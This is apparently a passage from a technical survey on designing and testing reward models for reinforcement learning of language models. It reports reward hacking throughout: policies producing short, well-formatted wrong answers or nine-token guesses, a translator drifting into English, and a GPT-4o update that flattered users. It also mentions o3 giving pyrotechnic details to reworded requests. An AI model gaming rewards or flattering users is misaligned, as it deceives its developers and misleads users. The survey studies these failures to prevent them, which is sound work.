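One response to these problems is to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, keeping at least three criteria. It scores all rollouts for a prompt with the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, and the program ignores the verdicts on the removed criteria, so the method needs no extra judging.

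Randomly dropping criteria at each step is meant to make narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose one response beats the other rollouts by 4 points and each criterion has an even chance of staying. If the lead comes from one criterion worth 4 points, it is either 4 or 0 at any step. If it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, it is between 1 and 3 points 88% of the time. The average lead is 2 either way, but the signal is noisier for the response that depends on one criterion, which should slow the learning of that trick. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

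They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on new prompts, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score (%) | Average score, steps 400–600 (%) | Credited only by the training judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
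| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping about 30% of the criteria gave slightly smaller gains, and dropping 60% in the medical runs did worse than dropping none. The benefit comes late in training, after the stronger judge's score has peaked.

The science result is more convincing than the medical one. Nearly every setting had only one run, but the researchers repeated the medical run for the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. The two runs had late averages of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% with no criteria dropped. The 2-point medical gain in the table is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between these two runs with the same settings.

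Many rubrics also state the same requirement more than once. In one example, three criteria all say that a childhood elbow injury becomes rare after about age five. If each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes. The 2.8-point gain comes from the repeated medical setting, where comparing the other pair of runs would give a 1.1-point loss.

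Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the science runs, the 8-billion-parameter model still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have preserved most of the quality in either case. A developer could look for the peak with occasional checks by a stronger judge, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The judge-free warning sign from Mahmoud and colleagues might find the peak more cheaply, but the dropout study didn't test that method. Dropout also can't supply a missing criterion, so if the full rubric doesn't cover invented statistics, a random part of it won't either.

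### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can look for missing criteria in advance by trying to cheat the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a separate group, automated this with a method called RubricArmor:

1. An attacker model writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
2. The attack counts only if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious.
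3. A repair model makes a small change to the rubric.
4. The change stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted change. In one example, the answer to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The first rubric covers only the city's name, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on where the city is.

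To test the rubrics, the researchers measured how often each method's scores favoured the better of two responses, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt were right 70.1% of the time, the best competing method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote passing answers without trying to make them bad. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the gain came mainly from better criteria.

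They then used the rubrics to train three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best competing method won slightly more often on AlpacaEval 2 (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor led 33.6% to 31.9% after a correction for response length. This suggests its policy relied less on longer answers, which is relevant given what happened in the medical runs.

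That evidence about reward hacking is indirect. Unlike the dropout study, Yang and colleagues' study didn't track how far the training judge's score drifted from a stronger judge's during training. It also used one model as the attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer. Any defect this model misses will stay in the rubric, and if it wrongly flags a defect, the repair may penalise good answers. The researchers acknowledge that the second judge's errors can carry over. A policy also gets far more attempts to find a weakness during training than the attacker gets in seven rounds.

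Some repairs also make the rubric harder to apply. An attack on the café rubric might produce the response with invented statistics, and the repair might add a criterion against made-up figures. The judge would then have to identify which figures are false, and a cheap judge may be unable to.

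## Combining the trait reward with other rewards

A developer who wants a playful model also wants correct answers, and rewarding playfulness alone does nothing to keep the answers correct. For example, the policy that Kundu and colleagues trained without helpfulness data became evasive. A KL penalty slows such losses, but it doesn't distinguish a change in tone from a drop in accuracy. Developers therefore almost always combine a trait reward with a reward for the main job, such as correctness or helpfulness, and they need a rule for combining the scores into one number.

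### Ways to combine two scores

In this table, m is the main reward and t is the trait reward.

| Method | Formula | What it invites at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁m + w₂t | A high score on one makes up for a zero on the other, so the policy may pursue only the easier one |
| Multiplication | m × t | A zero on either cancels the other, and a group of rollouts that all score zero teaches nothing |
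| Gating | m + λt if m reaches a threshold, otherwise m | The policy gets no training in the trait on prompts where it always fails the main task |
| Constraint | Maximise average m while average t is at least d | The policy gains nothing by exceeding d, and can fail badly on some prompts if it does well on others |
| Reward by prompt type | r_k for prompts of type k | The policy may show the trait only on the types of prompt where it earns a reward |

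Suppose correctness is 0 or 1 and playfulness runs from 0 to 1. Adding the two scores with equal weight gives 1 point to both a wrong answer full of jokes and a correct but dry one. Multiplying them gives both answers 0. A gate with λ = 0.5 gives the wrong answer 0, the dry one 1, and a correct and playful one 1.5, which is probably the order the developer wants.

Multiplication also requires scores that can't go below zero, because the product of two negative scores is positive. The zero point of a preference model's scores is arbitrary, so a developer has to convert those scores to a fixed range first.

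### Scale

Two rewards added with equal weights have unequal influence if their scores vary by different amounts. Suppose that, within a group of rollouts, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 and playfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The fourth column below shows the totals after GRPO normalises them by their average and standard deviation. The last column shows the result of normalising each reward separately before adding them.

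| Rollout | Helpfulness | Playfulness | Sum, then normalise | Normalise, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | +1.09 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.4 | −1.09 | −2 |

With the plain sum, the helpfulness reward dominates the update, so training reinforces rollout 2, one of the less playful ones, and discourages rollout 3, one of the more playful. Normalising the two rewards separately gives them equal weight, so training neither reinforces nor discourages either rollout.

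*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the normalised total is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. With standard deviations of 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for playfulness, the sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005, so the correlations are 0.995 for helpfulness and 0.10 for playfulness. If each reward is normalised separately before they are added, both correlations are 1/√2, or 0.71.

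Ichihara and colleagues found the same problem in a translation task. They rewarded small models for accurate translation into Japanese and for readability, and the readability scores varied more. One Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, returning simplified English with a readability score of 0.99. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When each reward was normalised separately, that rose to 68.8%.

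A developer could instead multiply the playfulness score by ten, but the standard deviations change as the policy learns. Separate normalisation adjusts automatically, though it also amplifies noise. If the playfulness scores were 0.501 and 0.499, normalisation would turn them into the same +1 and −1 as before, and a judge's random errors would count as much as a real difference in helpfulness. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation. According to *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), this stabilises a reward that is nearly constant within a group, but it has little effect unless the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

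### An easy reward beside a hard one

Rewards on the same scale can still differ in how hard they are to obtain. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to produce short, well-formatted wrong answers, which receive two of the three points.

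The researchers then tried changing the weights during training, giving more weight to any reward that was lagging, unstable or no longer improving. On three mathematics benchmarks, one model's average accuracy was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with changing weights. However, changing the weights gave format and length scores about 25 points lower than fixed weights did, so it is the better choice only if accuracy matters more than format and length.

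Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why the easier reward tends to win. Their simplified model has two pass-or-fail rewards and two behaviours. The easy behaviour always earns the trait reward. The hard one aims at the main reward and sometimes misses. If a rule treats the two rewards alike, the easy behaviour's lead in expected reward is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × the value of one success,

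where η is the chance that a response earns both rewards and ρ is the hard behaviour's chance of earning the main reward in the remaining cases. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the lead is 0.09. It is small but always positive, and they prove that idealised GRPO training ends at the easy behaviour from any starting point.

Giving the trait a smaller weight can have no effect under GRPO. Suppose eight rollouts all get a hard problem wrong and four of them are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short rollouts score 0.1 and the long ones 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the short rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A weight of 0.5 produces the same advantages.

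Li and colleagues tested several rules on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Rule | Solved within four attempts (%) | Average length (tokens) | Correct and short (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63.4 | 310 | 11.8 |
| Equal sum | 22.0 | 9 | 20.7 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 21.3 | 9 | 20.0 |
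| Lower of the two scores | 21.9 | 9 | 20.5 |
| Constraint | 22.2 | 9 | 20.6 |
| Separate normalisation | 21.7 | 9 | 20.2 |
| Brevity gated on correctness | 58.1 | 175 | 33.2 |

Under every combination rule except the gate, adding the brevity reward led the policy to guess an answer in nine tokens. The gate gave 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct but long answer, and 1 for a correct and short answer. It reduced accuracy by 5 points and average length by 44%.

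Taking the lower of the two scores, which is the same as multiplying them when they are pass-or-fail, failed even though it gives nothing for a short wrong answer. It probably failed because it also gives nothing for a correct long answer. The untrained model was both correct and short only 0.3% of the time, so lucky guesses may have been the easiest rewarded responses to find. *LANG* (2026), a method for reasoning in many languages, similarly gives a reward only if a response meets all of its conditions, which are being correct, in the language of the question and in the right format. Such a rule is safer when the policy already meets all the conditions fairly often.

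In a second test, the extra reward simulated a flaw in a grader by giving credit for any negative final answer. The 0.9 to 0.1 weighted sum barely harmed the 4-billion-parameter model, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 4.0% of problems, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another. With the gate, both models performed as well as they did when trained on correctness alone.

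These extra rewards were artificial and unusually easy to earn, so an ordinary trait reward may do less damage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form of separate normalisation, which the researchers used to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a more generous length limit of 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 53.1% with an ordinary length reward but rose to 57.7% when only correct answers could earn that reward. The share of responses over the limit fell from 85.6% to 0.2% with the ordinary reward and to 12.3% with the restricted one.

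Lowering the weight of the ungated length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. After Liu and colleagues added the gate, lower weights led to steadily more overlong responses.

Gating and separate normalisation can thus work together. However, the training logs in *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) cover four attempts to use Liu and colleagues' normalisation method, none of which beat a reward gated on correctness. The diagnosis was that normalising the extra rewards diluted the correctness signal, although one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

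A gate requires the developer to know which reward matters most and to have a reliable scorer for it. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and gating on the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. In their mathematics tests, the extra rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. Most developers already know which reward comes first, but a large movement in the same test could be a sign that a trait reward has an easy shortcut. A reward that moves the policy little may still be a poor match for what the developer wants.

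### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI multiplied rewards together when it changed how its models handle risky requests. Its earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse, which made their behaviour depend on wording. For example, o3 refused a blunt request for details of how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge, but gave the same details when the request sounded like an engineering problem.

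Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which scores the response instead of classifying the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a borderline case. The helpfulness score is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal and offers useful alternatives.

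Suppose a question has both innocent and dangerous uses. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a general answer without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. Their combined rewards are 0 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. A bare refusal that scored 0 for helpfulness would earn the same reward as the complete answer. Giving credit for a well-explained refusal avoids that tie when the model should not answer at all.

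Multiplying the two scores still lets a high score on one partly make up for a lower score on the other. A response with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.7 earns 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 earned by a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness of 0.6. The safety scorer therefore has to give scores close to zero to anything the developer would never accept.

To test the method, the OpenAI researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new model was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly innocent or clearly malicious ones. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and concrete alternatives score 3, so much of the gain may come from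 the alternatives that the new model's reward encouraged.

Human reviewers provide a more independent check, because they did not see OpenAI's content policy. On 2,000 prompts related to illegal or harmful activity, they rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

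OpenAI also used the method for GPT-5. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward. Even the controlled experiment changed both the fine-tuning examples and the reward. It also did not compare multiplying the rewards with adding them, so its results support the training method as a whole more than the choice to multiply.

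### Setting a threshold

A constraint suits a trait that only has to be good enough. *LACONIC* (2026) gives an example for response length, where the aim is to maximise the task reward while keeping the average length within a budget B. Training maximises

average task reward − λ × (average length / B − 1)

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the budget is 1,000 tokens and responses average 1,200, the bracket equals 0.2 and λ rises, which makes length more costly. When responses are under budget, λ falls towards zero.

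Averaging across prompts is desirable for length, because it lets a policy use more tokens on hard problems and fewer on easy ones. It is more worrying for honesty or safety, because harmless answers to thousands of easy prompts could offset a few dangerous ones. A developer can reduce this risk by setting separate thresholds for the prompts that matter most.

If the policy can't reach the threshold, λ keeps rising until the constraint overwhelms the main reward. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits the average harmfulness of a helpful model, sets a maximum for λ, but average harm may then stay above the threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps λ fixed and applies the penalty only while average harm exceeds the threshold, so the policy gets no extra reward for being more cautious than the developer asked.

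### DeepSeek-R1's language reward

A plain sum can work when the trait reward is modest and the main reward is strong. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one to make its reasoning model easier to read. An earlier version, trained only on rewards for correct answers and correct format, often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company added a reward for language consistency:

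language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

DeepSeek added a language reward directly to the rest of the reward. It equals the fraction of a response's reasoning that is in the target language, so a response with nine-tenths of its reasoning in that language earns 0.9. A response could earn the full point with fluent nonsense in the target language, so the other rewards are needed to keep the reasoning useful.

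DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on the larger model's outputs. The reward kept language consistency stable during reinforcement learning, whereas the model mixed languages more and more without it. With the reward, the model performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted this drop in performance because people prefer reasoning they can read.

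The company therefore knew roughly how much the trait reduced performance, at least for one small model on two benchmarks. Any developer adding a trait reward can make the same comparison by training once with the reward and once without it. Some traits may reduce performance less. When Zheng and colleagues added a consistency reward to a reward for correctness, consistency on one benchmark rose from 80.6% to 83.1% without reducing correctness, though their full method slightly lowered accuracy on some other benchmarks.

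DeepSeek also used different rewards for different prompts. Programs checked the answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. For general prompts, a reward model scored either helpfulness or safety, depending on the prompt's dataset. The language reward applied to all prompts. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning problems because it had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that using them for longer could raise the reward while coding scores fell.

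Splitting rewards by prompt type avoids using an unreliable scorer on tasks that don't need it, but it also leaves some behaviour unscored on some prompts. If responses to safety prompts are rewarded only for being safe, the policy can refuse those prompts without losing reward for being unhelpful. A trait may also fail to spread to prompts where it isn't rewarded, as Khursheed and colleagues found, although the traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded did spread.

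### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a reward to a mixture that already works can reduce the influence of the other rewards, even if their weights stay the same. Suppose training uses one reward, and a developer adds a second with the same standard deviation and no correlation with the first. The first reward's correlation with the normalised total then falls from 1 to 0.71.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes something like this contributed to a failed update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

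The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

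OpenAI did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed the new signal, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Most of the tests before release looked good. OpenAI's standard evaluations showed nothing worrying, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in it.

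Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Two days after the release, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when user trials look good.

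## Testing a reward model before training on it

Testing a reward model takes far less compute than training a policy against it, because most tests need only some responses and their scores. Developers usually start by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs, which are labelled pairs kept out of the reward model's training data. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way with 100 pairs and about 3.5 with 400.

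Testing a reward model on held-out labelled pairs can show that it has failed to learn from its labels, but can't reveal faults in the labels themselves. If labellers tended to choose the longer response, a reward model that mostly measures length will do well on their held-out pairs.

### Benchmarks

Using pairs from other sources partly solves this problem. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on these. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have already trained on them.

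One area, called Ties, tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. Both right answers outscore the wrong one, but the gap between them is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on these scores would do more to make the policy always say "red" than to stop it saying "brown". A reward for a trait such as playfulness can have the same problem, since there are many equally good ways to be playful.

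Malik and colleagues then checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. In a best-of-n test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

The benchmark scores predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the open model Tulu 3 8B with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly. These had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu family, though both descend from the same Llama base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had trained on different kinds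 of prompts from those used in PPO.

The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. It advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. The researchers reported the best checkpoint of each PPO run, so their comparison wouldn't show whether a policy improved and then got worse.

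A general benchmark also contains few examples of any particular trait. To test a reward model for one, a developer needs pairs of responses that differ in that trait but are equally good in other respects. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to make such pairs. For each question, a model wrote one response that met a particular user's wishes and another that avoided them. People then rated how well each response met those wishes, from 1 to 5. The responses written to meet them averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and the others averaged 1.4 to 1.5.

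The first kind of response was slightly better in general quality, with helpfulness averaging about 4.9 compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the second, so a reward model could get some pairs right without detecting the user's wishes. Even so, the best of the tested models got at most 75.9% of pairs right in any subject area. Most of the errors may have occurred because the main test didn't show the reward models the user's history.

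### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judge models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. On pairs from RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B was right 87.9% of the time and RRM-32B 88.5%. On two other benchmarks, their scores differed by less than one point.

The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on outside tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

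Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to judges reaching correct verdicts for bad reasons. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list, while the other is cold. A judge that picks the sympathetic response because of its list gets this pair right, but during training the policy can get the same approval by adding lists to cold responses.

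To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each label, then check whether the judge's reasons matched it. On RewardBench 2, the reasons didn't match for 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 36.7% of RRM-32B's.

Results from two judges can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, and a judge's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict. But a second result makes that explanation more plausible. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B further as a judge and rewarded only correct verdicts, its accuracy barely changed (88.1%), but the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons rose to 29.0%. Rewarding it only when both verdict and reasons were right cut that share to 14.6% and raised accuracy to 92.0%.

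A developer can read the reasons behind fifty of a judge model's correct verdicts in an afternoon, but has to infer the reasons behind a preference model's scores from how those scores change.

### Scores that barely differ

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, but training also depends on how much higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studies the effect of these gaps through reward variance, which is the average squared difference between each response's score and the mean score, taken over the policy's responses to one prompt.

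Suppose a policy gives a good response half the time, a mediocre one half the time, and gibberish almost never. Two reward models score these responses on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Response | How often the policy gives it | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | −1 | 0.3 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B gets one wrong by scoring gibberish above the mediocre response. But the good response is only 0.01 above the policy's average score under model A, and 0.4 above it under model B. The first update towards the good response is therefore 40 times as strong with model B. Nearly all of model A's score range separates gibberish from everything else, which doesn't help train a policy that doesn't write gibberish.

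Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3), so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. They also show that, at almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others.

They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. Some of the reward models they trained learned from pairs of the policy's own responses, and others from pairs in a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but slow teacher by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. All scores were on the same overall scale:

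| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Accuracy still matters, because with longer training the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

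After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of accuracy and variance was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built as an extreme case, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact values.

To run this test, a developer samples several responses per prompt from the policy about to be trained, scores them with each candidate reward model, puts the scores on the same scale, and compares their variance across the reward models. The result applies only to that policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all. GRPO's normalisation enlarges small gaps between scores, but also enlarges noise.

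High variance is not enough either. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, a small open reward model had the highest variance for every policy they tried. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

A matched pair consists of two responses that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. If the feature shouldn't matter, the scores should be about equal. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied tests of this kind to five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard:

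| Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words, then with the same correct answer stretched to about 480 | The oldest model favoured the stretched answer, while several newer ones penalised it |
| Doubt | Begin the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Order | Move the correct option within a list | Results varied by 2% to 28% depending on position |
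| Flattery | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise gets right | The wrong answer won 24% to 63% of the time |
| Writing style | Compare scores with how typical the text is of a given language model | Correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

The length result suggests that correcting a bias can introduce the opposite one. The developers of the newer models had chosen training data to remove a preference for long answers, but some of the models then scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. A test that checks only for a preference for long answers would miss this.

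To test a reward for a trait, the developer needs two sets of response pairs. In the first, the two responses differ only in the trait, and their scores should differ. The second set checks that the score stays the same when something other than the trait changes. For example, a reward for modesty should favour a response in which the model admits a real gap in its knowledge over one in which it hides the gap, but adding "I may be wrong" to the start of a response that is certainly right shouldn't raise the score.

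Writing matched pairs takes time, so it's sensible to look for simple correlations first. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and layout by counting paragraph breaks. A short program can do both for thousands of existing responses. Matched pairs can also test for leanings that a reward model inherits from its base model, such as the preference for "freedom" or "love" that Christian and colleagues measured.

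### Correcting a known bias

Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that needs no retraining. It changes the network's internal state (a long list of numbers, h, from which the last layer computes the score) in three steps:

1. Run matched pairs through the reward model and record h for each response.
2. Subtract the average h of responses without the feature from the average h of responses with it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents the feature.
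3. For every new response, replace h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p, and compute the score from what remains.

Suppose h had only two numbers, the second of which tracks length, and the score was the first number plus half the second. A long response with h = (2, 4) would score 4, and a short one with h = (2, 1) would score 2.5. Removing the second number would give both a score of 2. When the score is linear in h, as it is here, editing the weights that produce it has the same effect as editing h. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits those weights to correct for listed features such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

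The correction reduced the biases for length and expressed doubt in all five models, and the order bias in three. Fein and colleagues also tested the correction by choosing the best of 64 responses to each new prompt. It cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04, and raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing the direction for agreement with the user didn't solve flattery, because it also made the reward models less likely to favour the user's answer when the user was right. The researchers conclude that the models' representation of agreement overlaps with useful information. Style biases also seem too complex for a single direction to capture.

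Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the correction for doubt and fell to 69.3% after the corrections for length and order. The researchers count neither result as a meaningful loss because they allow a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart.

The strength of the correction also needs testing. In a separate experiment, the researchers appended a stated confidence level to answers and checked whether the reward model favoured high confidence only for answers it had judged correctly. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The researchers didn't train any policies against the corrected models, so the effect on reinforcement learning is unknown.

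### Deleting and swapping parts of the input

A developer can also remove part of the input that should affect the score and see whether the score changes. Xu, Dong and colleagues did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), using reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Deleting the problem changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution's steps. Changing the numbers in the problem changed the scores much more than deleting the problem did, especially for school-level problems.

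A reward model's choice of solutions hardly depended on whether its input included the problem. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4% on four benchmarks with a single answer per problem. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the average to 66.5%, and it was still 66.1% when the problem was left out of the reward model's input.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it solves the problem. The evidence for this is mixed. Solutions usually restate the problem's main numbers, so a reward model can often infer the question from the solution. The large effect of changing the numbers also shows that the reward model uses the problem when it is present. Still, a consistent solution based on a misreading of the problem could score well.

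A stricter test uses pairs of similar questions with different answers. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired, for example, a question about the primary colours in additive colour models with one about those in subtractive models. A reward model passes if it scores a question's own answer above the other question's answer.

Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama passed 53.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When Shen and colleagues kept the answer fixed and swapped the questions, the rate was 49.4%. Three of the researchers judged 100 examples themselves and scored about 82% on both versions. The models are old and weak by current standards, but the test is still useful because they were trained on ordinary human preferences from the same datasets. The researchers also found that policies trained with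 a more consistent reward model gave more useful responses.

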